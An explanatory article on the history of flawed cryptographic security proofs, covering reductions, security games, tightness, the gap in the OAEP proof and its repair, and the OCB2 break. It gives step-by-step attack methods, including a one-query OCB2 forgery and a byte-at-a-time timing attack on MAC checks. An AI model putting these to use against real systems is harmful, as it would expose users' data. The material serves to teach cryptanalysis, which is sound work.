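# Flawed security proofs and attacks outside the model in the history of cryptography

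## What a security proof says and where it can fail

In cryptography, a security proof shows how to turn any successful attack on a scheme into an algorithm that solves a mathematical problem. If nobody can solve the problem in feasible time, nobody can break the scheme. Cryptographers also call such a proof a reduction, and it relies on a hardness assumption, which is the claim that nobody can solve the problem in feasible time. This claim is unproven. For instance, decades of work have not produced a feasible method for factoring large integers, but nobody has proved that factoring them must take a long time.

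Schemes with security proofs protect web traffic, card payments and software updates, but a good number of them have failed. In some cases, a reader found an error in the proof years after publication. In others, the proof was correct, but its numerical guarantee was too weak to be meaningful, or somebody solved the problem that was assumed to be hard. There have also been attacks outside the model, in which attackers used information that the theorem did not cover, such as the time a server takes to reply.

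Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the idea of provable security in the early 1980s, for public-key encryption, and for years it remained a subject for theorists. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) gives some of the reasons: the schemes with proofs were slow, the theory ignored the ciphers that engineers used most, and its results were stated in terms of "polynomial time" when engineers needed numbers. In the 1990s Bellare and Phillip Rogaway began to prove theorems about fast, practical schemes. Rogaway, in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, credits this work with ending the field's association with inefficient designs. By 1999 standards bodies counted a proof in a scheme's favour. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019), a survey by two long-standing critics of the field's claims,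 says that proofs became central in the late 1990s and that anyone who now proposes a protocol without one should expect the leading conferences to reject it.

### Turning a forger into a solver

Leslie Lamport's one-time signature, from the 1970s, is simple enough that its reduction can be shown in full. It needs only a one-way function f, which is easy to compute, but given y = f(x) for a random x, it is infeasible to find any input that f maps to y. To sign a single bit, Alice picks two random secret values x₀ and x₁ and publishes y₀ = f(x₀) and y₁ = f(x₁). She then reveals x₀ to sign the bit 0 or x₁ to sign the bit 1. Anyone can check the signature by applying f to it and comparing the result with the published value for that bit. Alice can use each key to sign only once.

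Suppose that a forger exists. It sees the public key, may ask for one signature, and then with probability ε produces a valid signature on the other bit. Reyzin, in *Digital Signatures*, shows how to use this forger as a subroutine to invert f at a given value y:

1. Toss a coin. If it shows 0, pick a random x₀ and compute y₀ = f(x₀), exactly as Alice would. (If it shows 1, swap the roles of 0 and 1 throughout.)
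2. Put y in the place of y₁ and start the forger on the public key (y₀, y).
3. If the forger asks for a signature on 0, hand over x₀. If it asks for a signature on 1, give up, because that signature is the value being sought.
4. The forger must now sign the bit 1. Its forgery is an input that f maps to y.

The forger cannot tell which half of the key came from outside, since y is also the image of a random input. Its request therefore matches the coin half the time, and the solver succeeds with probability ε/2. A message of l bits needs 2l secret values, and the solver must also guess a position at which the forged message will differ from the signed one. Kalai (2025) shows in *Lecture 9* that the solver then succeeds with probability at least ε/(2l). So if no feasible algorithm inverts f with probability above δ, no feasible forger succeeds with probability above 2lδ, but the proof does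 not establish that f is one-way.

Before 1984 many researchers thought that no such proof could exist for signatures. The solver has to answer the forger's requests, so it seems to need the secret key. But if it has the key, it could make the forgery itself and gains no information from the forger's. The steps above avoid this problem because the solver holds only half of the key. It answers requests with that half and gains information only when the forger uses the other half.

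### Building blocks and what people make from them

Most practical schemes are built from a few components. A trapdoor permutation, of which RSA is the usual example, is a one-way function that rearranges a set of strings and that the holder of a secret can reverse. A hash function maps an input of any length to a short value of fixed length, and it should normally be infeasible to find two inputs with the same value. A block cipher, such as DES or its successor AES, encrypts fixed-size blocks with a secret key. In proofs, cryptographers model it as a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

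Other constructions provide the protections that users care about. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes with a shared secret key so the receiver can check that nobody altered the message. Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the receiver detect any change to the ciphertext.

A scheme can be insecure even if its components are secure. If a sender encrypts each block of a long file separately with DES, equal blocks of the file give equal blocks of ciphertext, and an eavesdropper can see the repetitions. Bellare uses this example to explain what reductions are for. The problem is the sender's misuse of DES rather than DES itself, and a reduction from the security of the scheme to the security of the cipher would rule out this kind of misuse.

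### The security model as a game

A security theorem needs an exact definition of "break". Cryptographers write this definition as a game between an attacker and a referee who holds the keys. The rules of the game, called the security model, fix what the attacker may see, what it may ask for, and what counts as a win.

For signatures, the attacker receives the public key, collects signatures on as many messages of its choice as it likes, and wins if it then produces a valid signature on any other message. This rule is deliberately generous to the attacker. In the simplest form of RSA signing, for example, the signature on a number m is m^d mod n, where d is the secret exponent, so multiplying the signatures on two messages gives a valid signature on their product. The product may be gibberish, but the definition still counts this as a break because, as Reyzin points out, nobody can say in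 advance what will be meaningful in every application.

The corresponding game for public-key encryption is the chosen-ciphertext game. Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, sets it out in five stages:

1. The key generation algorithm produces a public key and a private key. The attacker receives the public key.
2. The attacker sends ciphertexts to a decryption oracle, a black box that decrypts whatever it receives and returns the result. The attacker may construct these ciphertexts in any way at all.
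3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, x₀ and x₁. An encryption oracle picks one of them at random, encrypts it, and returns the target ciphertext y*.
4. The attacker goes on using the decryption oracle, for any ciphertext except y*.
5. The attacker guesses which of the two messages y* contains.

A blind guess is right half the time, so an attacker's success is measured by its advantage, the distance between its probability of guessing right and 1/2. A scheme is secure in this model if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. Omitting stage 4 gives a weaker notion, security against "lunchtime" attacks, in which the attacker loses the oracle once the target arrives. Shoup notes that this is not enough for many applications. An eavesdropper who captures a ciphertext can often send altered copies to the server and watch what happens, an attack that only stage 4 covers.

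The game usually gives the attacker more than it would get in practice, because real servers seldom decrypt messages for strangers. But the oracle returns only a plaintext or a rejection, so the game leaves out what a real attacker might learn from decryption time, power use or error messages that depend on where decryption failed.

### The random oracle model

For some efficient schemes, nobody could find a security proof based on the ordinary properties of hash functions. In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) proposed proving such schemes secure with a truly random function in place of the hash function, then using a well-chosen hash function in practice. In the random oracle model, everyone, including the attacker, can query this random function. It returns an independent random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated. Querying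 it is the only way to learn anything about its outputs.

The security proof for Full Domain Hash, a signature scheme from the same work, relies on the random oracle. Alice signs a message m by hashing it and applying the secret inverse of a trapdoor permutation f. Her signature is s = f⁻¹(h(m)), and anyone can check that f(s) = h(m). To invert f at a value y, a solver runs a forger and answers its hash queries in place of the random oracle. For every message but one, the solver picks a random s and returns f(s) as the hash, which looks random and lets the solver sign that message later without the trapdoor. For the remaining message, which it chooses by guessing, it returns y. If the forger produces a signature on that message, the signature is the inverse of y.

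Outside the model, the solver cannot choose what the hash function returns, because a real hash function's outputs are fixed and anyone can compute them. Bellare acknowledged this in 1999. He said the proof excludes only attacks that treat the hash function as a black box, but argued that cryptanalysts attacking such schemes usually treat it that way.

### How much is lost on the way

A reduction can be correct and still lose most of the security that it starts from. Say that the attacker takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and that the solver built from it takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. The tightness gap is

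T′ε / (Tε′).

For Lamport's scheme with 256-bit messages, the solver runs for about as long as the forger, but its chance of success is 512 times smaller, so the gap is about 2⁹. Reyzin shows that this loss is real, since anyone who can invert f with some small probability can forge with roughly 512 times that probability. For Full Domain Hash, the gap is about the number of hash values the forger computes, which might be 2⁶⁰ for an attacker with its own hardware. Jean-Sébastien Coron later gave a better reduction for the RSA version. Its loss depends on the number of signatures the attacker obtains, which the signer can limit.

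If the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ operations and the gap is 2⁴⁰, the theorem rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁴⁰ operations, which an ordinary computer can perform in minutes. An attack that takes about 2⁴⁰ operations need not exist. Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, observes that someone may yet find a tighter reduction, and that even a loose one is evidence that the design has no shortcut around the hard problem. But a loose reduction does not help in choosing key sizes.

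Concrete security means stating theorems in actual numbers so that such losses are visible. Bellare gives a bound for CBC-MAC, a MAC made from a block cipher. With 64-bit blocks, an attacker who has seen q tagged messages of n blocks each can forge a new tag with probability at most (3q²n² + 1)/2⁶⁴, plus a term for weaknesses in the cipher. After a million messages of 16 blocks, the first term is about 1 in 24,000. After 2²⁸ such messages, about 34 gigabytes of data, it is 3, so the bound guarantees nothing, because no probability exceeds 1. With 128-bit blocks and the same traffic, the term stays below 1 in 10¹⁸. An asymptotic theorem, which describes only what happens as keys grow without limit, would not distinguish between these cases.

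### Where the argument can break

Koblitz and Menezes divide provable security into four components: a description of the protocol, the definitions that make up the security model, the assumptions, and the proof. They add a fifth step, interpreting the theorem as a guarantee for people who want to use the system. Any of these five can fail separately, and what remains of the theorem depends on which one fails.

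The description may assume something that the protocol never checks. A typical line reads "Bob sends Alice a group element", where the group is a particular set of numbers or points. If Alice does not check that the value she receives is in the group, a dishonest Bob can send one that isn't and may be able to work out her secret key from her replies. One method for checking many DSA signatures at once omitted a check of this kind. Its designers said that the earlier proof techniques carried over, but left out the details to save space. Colin Boyd and Chris Pavlovski then broke the method using signatures with a component outside the proper group.

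Definitions fail when real attackers can do more than the game allows. In the standard game for symmetric encryption, the attacker submits a whole message and receives the whole ciphertext. Joux, Martinet and Valette noticed that a smart card may return each encrypted block immediately, so an attacker can choose the next block of the message after seeing the previous output. CBC encryption, a way of using a block cipher, is insecure against such an attacker, although the theorem that it is secure in the standard game still holds.

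If a proof's assumption turns out to be false, the theorem is still valid, but it no longer shows that the system is secure. This risk is greatest when the proof assumes the hardness of a problem that designers invented for a single scheme and few people have studied. At the extreme, in Damgård's words, the claim is hardly better than "the system is secure under the assumption that it is secure". One public-key system relied on the hardness of a new problem about quadratic equations, with parameters meant to require at least 2⁸⁰ operations from an attacker. Albrecht and colleagues recovered private keys in 5 minutes for one parameter set and 30 minutes for another.

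Only an error in the proof leaves the theorem unproved. Even then, the scheme may be secure. Shoup found a gap in the general proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption, but no attack on the RSA version. When a correct proof has a very large tightness gap, the theorem holds but gives a user almost no assurance of security.

People misinterpret a security proof when they apply a true theorem to a system it does not describe. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the order of operations in TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, gives authenticated encryption when combined with CBC, and he assured users that existing implementations of this kind were safe. His model left out the padding that TLS adds to fill the last block. Two years later Canvel and colleagues used the padding to recover plaintext. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson later wrote that the proof was mathematically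 correct but that the model did not capture how TLS works in practice.

Security can also fail in the implementation, because a proof covers the protocol's description and not the program that runs it. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, warn that a single programming error can make the most secure system completely insecure. This can happen even when the program computes every answer correctly. Bellare, Goldreich and Mityagin proved that an attacker who can submit MAC tags and learn whether each is valid is no better at forging than one who cannot. But if a server compares tags byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail. The attacker can then find a 16-byte tag one byte at a time, in at most 4,096 guesses plus repetitions to average out the noise, where blind search would need up to 2¹²⁸.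 The attack works because the theorem covers the server's yes-or-no answers but not the time it takes to give them.

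## The gap in the OAEP proof and its repair

Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP) mixes a message with random bits before encryption with RSA or another trapdoor permutation. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994 with a security argument, and it became the standard way to encrypt with RSA. For six years cryptographers believed that the argument proved security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. In 2000 Victor Shoup showed that the proof was missing a step, and that the usual methods could not supply it for trapdoor permutations in general.

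RSA needs padding because its ciphertexts are easy to manipulate. The plain RSA ciphertext of m is m^e mod N, where N is the public modulus and e the public exponent. *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA* (Pointcheval, 2002) describes a short chosen-ciphertext attack in which the attacker multiplies the target ciphertext by 2^e, has the result decrypted, and halves the answer. A 1993 padded scheme by Bellare and Rogaway had a proof of security against such attacks, but its ciphertexts were longer than the modulus. Engineers wanted ciphertexts exactly as long as the modulus, with one RSA operation to encrypt and one to decrypt.

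### The construction and the claim

Let f be a trapdoor permutation on strings of k bits. OAEP uses two public hash functions, G and H, which the proof treats as random oracles. The symbol ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ adds them bit by bit, so adding the same string twice cancels out. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random string r of k₀ bits and computes

s = G(r) ⊕ (x‖0…0), t = H(s) ⊕ r, y = f(s‖t).

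The sender appends k₁ zeros to the message before encrypting it. To decrypt the ciphertext y, the receiver inverts f to get s and t, recovers r as H(s) ⊕ t, and computes G(r) ⊕ s, which should be the message followed by k₁ zeros. If the zeros are missing, the receiver rejects y. In the sample RSA version, r has 128 bits and there are 128 bits of redundancy, so a 512-bit modulus leaves room for a 192-bit message, enough for three 64-bit keys.

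Bellare and Rogaway's *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* proved two theorems about this scheme. The first is that an eavesdropper with no decryption oracle learns nothing about the message unless he can invert f. The second is that the scheme has a new property, plaintext awareness, which means roughly that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside it. Formally, this property requires an extractor, an algorithm that gives the same answer as real decryption using only the ciphertext and the list of hash queries its maker made. For OAEP, their extractor fails with probability at most q/2^k₀ + 1/2^k₁, where q is the number of queries to G. With k₀ = k₁ = 128 and q = 2⁶⁰, this bound is about 2⁻⁶⁸.

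They then claimed that plaintext awareness implies security against chosen-ciphertext attack. The intuition is that a decryption oracle should be useless to an attacker who already knows every answer it could give. They wrote of the implication, "We omit proofs of this, but the intuition is quite clear."

### Two properties with one name

The 1994 definition covers attackers who make ciphertexts from scratch. But in the chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker also receives the target ciphertext y*, which somebody else made, and may submit altered copies of it. The 1994 theorem does not apply to those copies, so it gives security only against lunchtime attacks. Shoup remarks that the 1994 paper does not make clear which of the two kinds of chosen-ciphertext security it claims.

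In 1998 Bellare and Rogaway, with Desai and Pointcheval, published a stronger definition of plaintext awareness. The attacker may collect ciphertexts made by others, and the extractor must still decrypt any new one the attacker produces. They proved that a scheme that has this property and is secure against eavesdroppers is also secure in the full chosen-ciphertext game. They also described OAEP as plaintext aware, but did not say in which sense or prove anything new about it.

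Both papers' proofs were valid. One showed that OAEP has the weak property, and the other showed that the strong property implies chosen-ciphertext security. Nobody had shown that OAEP has the strong property, or that the weak one is enough for chosen-ciphertext security. Pointcheval, a co-author of the 1998 paper, later conceded that everybody had believed OAEP was secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks, although no one had proved it.

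### Answering decryption requests without the key

To see whether the missing step could be filled in, Shoup looked at how the reduction would have to work. A solver wants to invert f at a given value. It runs the attacker with this value as the target y*, and it has to answer the attacker's decryption requests without the private key. It does so by keeping a record of every hash query:

1. For each recorded query r′ to G and each recorded query s′ to H, compute t′ = H(s′) ⊕ r′ and y′ = f(s′‖t′).
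2. If some y′ equals the submitted ciphertext y, compute G(r′) ⊕ s′. Return the message if the zeros are there, and reject otherwise.
3. If no y′ matches, reject.

Rejecting in the last case is almost always correct. If nobody has queried G at the r that belongs to y, G(r) is a fresh random string, and the k₁ zeros appear with probability 1/2^k₁. If nobody has queried H at s, r is random, and there is little chance that anyone has queried G at r.

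This argument holds only if "nobody" includes whoever created the target ciphertext, who queried G at some r* and H at some s*. The attacker never made those queries, and the solver has no record of them because it received y* from outside. If the attacker submits a ciphertext whose r equals r*, G(r) is already tied to the target and is not a fresh random string. The zeros may well appear, and the real decryption oracle would then accept a ciphertext that the solver rejects.

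Giving the solver r* and s* does not help, because together they determine s*‖t*, the value the solver must find. The solver would then not need the attacker.

The solver can safely reject any submitted ciphertext that shares s* with the target. Since the ciphertext differs from y*, its t must differ from t*, so its r differs from r*, and the zeros appear with negligible probability. This argument does not cover the other case, where r = r* but s ≠ s*.

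### An attacker that teaches the solver nothing

Shoup constructed an attacker that exploits exactly this case. It starts with an algorithm for inverting f, and a working reduction ought to be able to extract that ability from it. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Invert f at y* to obtain s* and t*.
2. Choose any nonzero string Δ as long as the message, and set s = s* ⊕ (Δ‖0…0).
3. Query H at s* and at s, and set t = t* ⊕ H(s*) ⊕ H(s).
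4. Submit y = f(s‖t) for decryption.

Because of the correction in step 3, the two copies of H(s) cancel when the receiver computes H(s) ⊕ t, leaving H(s*) ⊕ t*, which is r*. The receiver then computes G(r*) ⊕ s, which is the original message XORed with Δ and followed by k₁ zeros. The ciphertext is valid and differs from y*, so the oracle has to decrypt it. The attacker XORs the answer with Δ to recover the secret message.

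The attacker's two queries to H give the solver s* and s, but the attacker never queries G and never reveals t*. The solver therefore has the first part of the inverse but lacks the last k₀ bits, which in general it cannot compute from the rest. With k₀ = 128, there are too many possibilities to try. The solver also cannot answer the decryption request, because the answer depends on G(r*) and its record of G queries is empty.

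This shows that the standard reduction fails, but it is not a counterexample to OAEP's security, because no encryption built on f is secure against an attacker who can invert f. To get an insecure scheme, Shoup needed a permutation that is one-way but still lets the attacker make the same alteration.

Shoup supposed that some one-way trapdoor permutation f₀ on k₀-bit strings is "XOR-malleable", meaning that anyone given f₀(t) and a string δ can compute f₀(t ⊕ δ) without knowing t. From it he built f(s‖t) = s‖f₀(t). Inverting f requires inverting f₀, so f is also one-way. But f leaves s unencrypted, so an attacker can read s* from the target ciphertext and XOR it with a chosen Δ to get a new s. The attacker then uses the malleability of f₀ to XOR the hidden t* with H(s*) ⊕ H(s). One decryption request for the resulting ciphertext reveals the message. OAEP with this f is therefore insecure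 even in the random oracle model, although f meets the only condition that the 1994 paper set.

Nobody knows whether such an f₀ exists. Shoup pointed out that RSA comes close, because anyone can turn a^e mod N into (ab)^e mod N by multiplying by b^e. If OAEP combined H(s) and r by multiplication modulo N instead of ⊕, it would be insecure with an RSA-based f of the same shape, yet a general proof for OAEP ought to cover that variant too.

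### What the separation rules out

Shoup's stronger result uses an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that everyone, including attackers, can call. He proved that for some choice of oracle, XOR-malleable one-way trapdoor permutations exist. With that oracle available, OAEP can fail even though its underlying permutation is one-way.

Nearly all security proofs treat the attacker and the permutation as black boxes. The reduction calls them and uses their outputs without looking inside, so it must work for every attacker and every permutation, including ones that no real computer could run. It would therefore still work if everyone had the extra subroutine. OAEP is insecure in that world, so no black-box reduction can derive its chosen-ciphertext security from the one-wayness of f. The 1994 and 1998 arguments all relied on black-box reductions, so they could not have been completed.

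The result does not rule out a proof that uses a special property of a particular permutation, or one that assumes more than one-wayness. The security of RSA-OAEP, the version in the standards, therefore remained open.

### OAEP+ and the case of exponent 3

Shoup's own remedy was a modified scheme, OAEP+, which replaces the fixed zeros with a hash of the message and the random string:

s = (G(r) ⊕ x)‖H′(r‖x).

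An attacker who shifts the message by Δ now has to supply the matching value of H′, and for that it must query H′ at r* and the new message. The solver sees the query and can decrypt. Shoup proved that OAEP+ is secure against chosen-ciphertext attack in the random oracle model for any one-way trapdoor permutation. An attacker's advantage is at most the probability of inverting f, plus

(q_H′ + q_D)/2^k₁ + (q_D + 1)q_G/2^k₀,

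where each q counts the queries to the function in its subscript and q_D counts decryption requests.

The hash has to depend on r. In an earlier draft, Shoup also claimed security for a simpler variant that appends a hash of the message alone, but Jean-Sébastien Coron found that the claim was wrong. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the target ciphertext encrypts one of two messages that the attacker picked, so the attacker can guess which one, compute how modifying it changes the hash, and adjust s to match.

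For RSA with exponent 3, Shoup found that the original OAEP needs no modification. Don Coppersmith had published an algorithm that finds small solutions of low-degree equations modulo N. If the solver knows s from the attacker's queries to H, the missing t is a solution of

(s·2^k₀ + t)³ ≡ y (mod N),

and Coppersmith's algorithm finds it, provided k₀ is at most a third of the length of N. For a 1024-bit modulus that allows 341 bits, far more than OAEP needs. The solver can now decrypt without any record of G queries, and it can complete the inverse of y* once it has s*. The proof looks inside RSA, so the separation does not apply to it.

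The method depends on a small exponent. For a general exponent e, the limit is the length of N divided by e, which is less than one bit for the popular exponent 65,537. Shoup noted the irony that Coppersmith had regarded his own algorithm as a reason to avoid exponent 3.

### Hiding half of the input

Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern gave the proof for all exponents in *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*. They submitted the paper to a public archive in November 2000, where it is numbered directly after Shoup's.

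The repair starts from a detail of Shoup's attack. The attacker avoids querying G at r*, but it does query H at s*. To make r equal r*, it must choose t so that H(s) ⊕ t = H(s*) ⊕ t*, and without querying H at s* it can choose the right t only by luck, with probability at most 1/2^k₀. So anyone who exploits the gap in the old proof must first find s*, the larger part of the inverse of y*.

Fujisaki and colleagues proved that OAEP is secure against chosen-ciphertext attack in the random oracle model whenever f is partial-domain one-way, meaning that it is infeasible to find s alone from f(s‖t). This assumption is stronger than ordinary one-wayness, because finding part of an input is never harder than finding all of it. Shoup's permutation s‖f₀(t) does not meet this condition, since its output contains all of s.

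For RSA the stronger assumption turns out to cost nothing except efficiency. Suppose that an algorithm finds the leading part of an RSA inverse, and that the solver wants the whole inverse w of y. The solver runs the algorithm on y and again on y·α^e mod N for a random α. The second inverse is αw mod N, because of the same multiplicative property that makes plain RSA easy to manipulate. Write w as s·2^k₀ + t and the second inverse as s′·2^k₀ + t′. The solver knows s and s′, and

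αt − t′ ≡ (s′ − αs)·2^k₀ (mod N).

Only t and t′ are unknown, and both are small compared with N. A standard technique for finding short vectors in a two-dimensional lattice recovers them for all but a tiny fraction of choices of α. So anyone who can find the leading part of an RSA inverse can find all of it, and the security of RSA-OAEP follows from the ordinary assumption that RSA is hard to invert.

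### The bound for real keys

The solver has to run the attacker twice and succeed both times, so its probability of success is roughly the square of the attacker's. In the full version of the proof, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2004) consider an attacker that runs for time t with advantage ε, here scaled so that a perfect attacker has ε = 1. They show how to invert RSA with a k-bit modulus with probability greater than

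ε² − 2ε·[(2q_D·q_G + q_D + q_G)/2^k₀ + 2q_D/2^k₁ + 32/2^(k−2k₀)]

in time at most

2t + q_H(q_H + 2q_G)·O(k³).

The terms in the square brackets are small. With k₀ = k₁ = 128, a 1024-bit modulus, 2³⁰ decryption requests and 2⁶⁰ queries to G, they add up to about 2⁻³⁷. The problem is the running time. The attacker's queries to H give a list of candidates for s*, so the solver has to try every pair from two lists. If the attacker makes 2⁶⁰ queries to each hash function, there are more than 2¹²⁰ pairs. The running time also includes a factor of k³, about 2³⁰ for a 1024-bit modulus, so the solver needs more than 2¹⁵⁰ operations.

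That guarantees a user nothing unless inverting RSA is even harder. Pointcheval estimated that the modulus would have to be longer than 4096 bits for the theorem to be meaningful. For 1024 bits, then the smallest size that experts advised, he put the proven security level at 2⁴⁰ operations, which he called clearly inadequate. As with any loose reduction, an attack that takes so few operations need not exist.

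The time bound is worse for the standardized version. RSA works on numbers below N, not on all k-bit strings, so the standard makes the padded message one byte shorter than the modulus. A random RSA challenge then has an inverse of the right size with probability less than 1/128. Okamoto and Pointcheval (2001) calculated in *RSA–REACT* that this raises the 2t in the time bound to 2¹⁷t. They were promoting their own rival scheme, REACT, whose reduction loses far less. They claimed a security level of 2⁸⁰ for it with the same 1024-bit modulus, but its ciphertexts are longer than OAEP's.

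OAEP+ does not solve this problem either. Shoup's reduction is more efficient than the one for RSA-OAEP, but it also tries all pairs of queries to G and H, and he acknowledged that it guarantees nothing useful for 1024-bit RSA. Only his proofs for exponent 3 gave meaningful guarantees at that size, and many people distrusted RSA with such a small exponent.

### Why the standard survived

OAEP owed its place in the standards largely to its proof. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the earlier RSA padding in the PKCS #1 standard, which had no security proof, by sending altered ciphertexts to servers and watching which ones they rejected. OAEP was then the only efficient RSA encryption scheme believed to have a proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, and it became part of version 2.0 of the standard.

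Nobody had an attack that exploited the gap in the original proof, and a replacement proof was ready before Shoup's paper appeared at the Crypto conference in 2001. Pointcheval thought RSA-OAEP could not have been trusted without a replacement. Fujisaki and colleagues concluded that users could go on trusting RSA-OAEP, but that anyone using OAEP with another permutation should take more care. Researchers have since checked a proof of OAEP's security by machine. None of these proofs covers an implementation that reveals why it rejected a ciphertext, and James Manger used that information to attack RSA-OAEP in 2001.

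Shoup wrote that RSA-OAEP turned out to be secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". Bellare and Rogaway had offered OAEP for any trapdoor permutation, and their argument did not use RSA's algebra. The scheme was safe in practice because almost everyone used it with RSA, whose multiplicative structure happens to make finding half of an inverse as hard as finding all of it. A standards body that paired OAEP with a permutation like Shoup's would have found no warning in the 1994 paper.

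## OCB2 and other published proofs found wrong

An error in the security proof for OCB2, a mode of authenticated encryption, led to attacks that need almost no computation, whereas the gap in the OAEP proof never led to an attack on RSA-OAEP. Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 with its proof in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standardized it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed how to forge a message after seeing a single encryption.

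Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu were rereading OCB2's security proof for educational purposes and looking for possible improvements when they noticed a small gap. Because they believed the design was secure, they first tried to repair the proof, but after several attempts they found ways to forge messages.

### How OCB2 encrypts

OCB2 encrypts and authenticates a message using a block cipher E, usually AES, with about as much computation as encryption alone. Every message needs a nonce N, a value that the sender must never use twice with the same key. The sender computes L = E(N) and derives the masks 2L, 4L, 8L and so on from it. The arithmetic is in a finite field where addition is ⊕, so 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L.

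Take a message of m full blocks, M[1] to M[m], with no additional header data. The sender computes

- C[i] = 2ⁱL ⊕ E(2ⁱL ⊕ M[i]) for every block except the last,
- C[m] = M[m] ⊕ Pad for the last block, where Pad = E(2ᵐL ⊕ len) and len is a block that encodes the length of M[m],
- the tag T = E(3·2ᵐL ⊕ Σ), where Σ = M[1] ⊕ … ⊕ M[m].

OCB2 masks both the input and the output of the block cipher E for every block but the last, a construction called XEX. For the last block and the tag, it masks only the input, which is called XE. The earlier blocks need the stronger XEX because the receiver runs E backwards to decrypt them. XE is meant to suffice for the last block and the tag because both parties run E forwards for these.

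### The rule that decryption breaks

Rogaway's proof treats XE and XEX as one component, a tweakable block cipher called XEX*. A tweakable block cipher takes an extra public input, the tweak, and should act like a separate random permutation for each tweak. In OCB2, the tweak contains the nonce and message position, which determine the mask, and a bit that selects XE or XEX.

Rogaway proved XEX* secure only against attackers who follow two rules. Minematsu and Inoue (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, state them as follows:

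1. The attacker never asks for a decryption with XE.
2. The attacker never uses XE and XEX with the same nonce and position, and so with the same mask.

The second rule is needed because the two constructions differ only in the output mask. Anyone who gives both the same input under the same mask and adds the results obtains the mask.

The proof for OCB2 then replaced XEX* with an ideal tweakable cipher and showed that the resulting mode is secure. The replacement is valid only if all calls to the cipher in the security game follow the two rules, including the calls made when the receiver tries to decrypt a forgery.

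The sender follows the rules because its nonces never repeat. But a forger can send the receiver a shorter ciphertext with a nonce that the sender has already used. Suppose the sender has encrypted two blocks under N, using XEX with mask 2L for the first. If the receiver then gets a one-block ciphertext under N, it processes that block as the last one, using XE with mask 2L, which breaks the second rule.

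Rogaway's paper dealt with the replacement only briefly. In its authenticity game, the attacker makes encryption queries and then submits a forgery, but the test of the forgery's validity happens outside the game. Minematsu and Inoue point out that the replacement argument needs this test inside the game, and that the test makes the forbidden call.

### A forgery from one encrypted message

The smallest attack has two steps:

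1. Ask the sender to encrypt, under nonce N, a two-block message with M[1] = len. With 128-bit blocks, len is simply the number 128 in binary. M[2] can be any full block. The attacker keeps C[1] and C[2] and ignores the tag.
2. Send the receiver the nonce N, the single block C′ = C[1] ⊕ len, and the tag T′ = M[2] ⊕ C[2].

The receiver always accepts. By the encryption rule, C[1] = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len). The receiver treats C′ as a last block, computes the pad E(2L ⊕ len), and decrypts C′ to

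M′ = C′ ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len) = 2L ⊕ len.

Since the message has only one block, Σ is M′ itself, and the correct tag is

E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len) = E(4L ⊕ len).

This value is the pad that hid M[2] in the original message. The attacker knows M[2] and C[2], so it knows the pad.

The attack works however strong the block cipher is, and shortening the tag does not prevent it. According to the proof, an attacker would need about 2⁶⁴ blocks of data when OCB2 is used with AES. Inoue and Minematsu confirmed the forgery on the OCB2 reference code and extended it to messages of any length. In the extended attack, the sender encrypts a message whose second-to-last block is len, and the attacker drops the last ciphertext block and adjusts the new last block and the tag.

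### From forgery to decryption

The forged message 2L ⊕ len is gibberish, but an attacker who sees the receiver's decryption can compute L from it. Since L = E(N) and the attacker chose N, the attacker now knows the block cipher's output on a chosen input and can repeat this for other inputs. An OCB2 ciphertext consists only of outputs of E combined with masks and message blocks, so the attacker can eventually construct a valid ciphertext and tag for any message. Inoue and Minematsu estimated that this universal forgery takes about one query for each block of the message and its header. A receiver that rejects repeated nonces stops their simplest follow-up forgery, but they also gave a version that uses a fresh nonce.

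They stated at first that the attacks did not break the privacy of OCB2. About two weeks later, Bertram Poettering showed how an attacker who can submit ciphertexts can break its privacy too. Three days later, *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) showed how to recover entire plaintexts. Poettering had found a way to simulate encryption with the underlying block cipher, and Iwata showed how to simulate decryption as well. An attacker who can do both can do anything the key holder can, without learning the key.

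The four researchers combined their results in a joint paper. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) notes that the privacy attacks require an active attacker, so they are no use to someone who only listens, and reports that ISO had begun to remove OCB2 from its standards. Two days after the first paper appeared, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2018) wrote that "the OCB2 story is terrifying", although he thought that its successor, OCB3, seemed safe.

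### Why OCB1 and OCB3 escaped

The attack requires the last block to be encrypted with XE, under a mask that XEX may also use in another query. OCB1, from 2001, uses XE for the last block but generates that mask differently. OCB3, from 2011, uses XEX for a full last block and XE with a separate mask for a partial one. Minematsu and Inoue found that using XEX for the last block is enough to fix OCB2, and that the original style of proof then works. The overall design of OCB was therefore sound, and the flaw came from a detail specific to OCB2.

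*A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces allowing for a break* (2024) describes an attack that breaks both the authenticity and confidentiality of OCB3 when it is used with short nonces. The cause is the way OCB3 processes nonces, together with an unstated condition that its security proof relies on. The paper, which grew out of work Jean Liénardy presented in 2023, also proposes several fixes.

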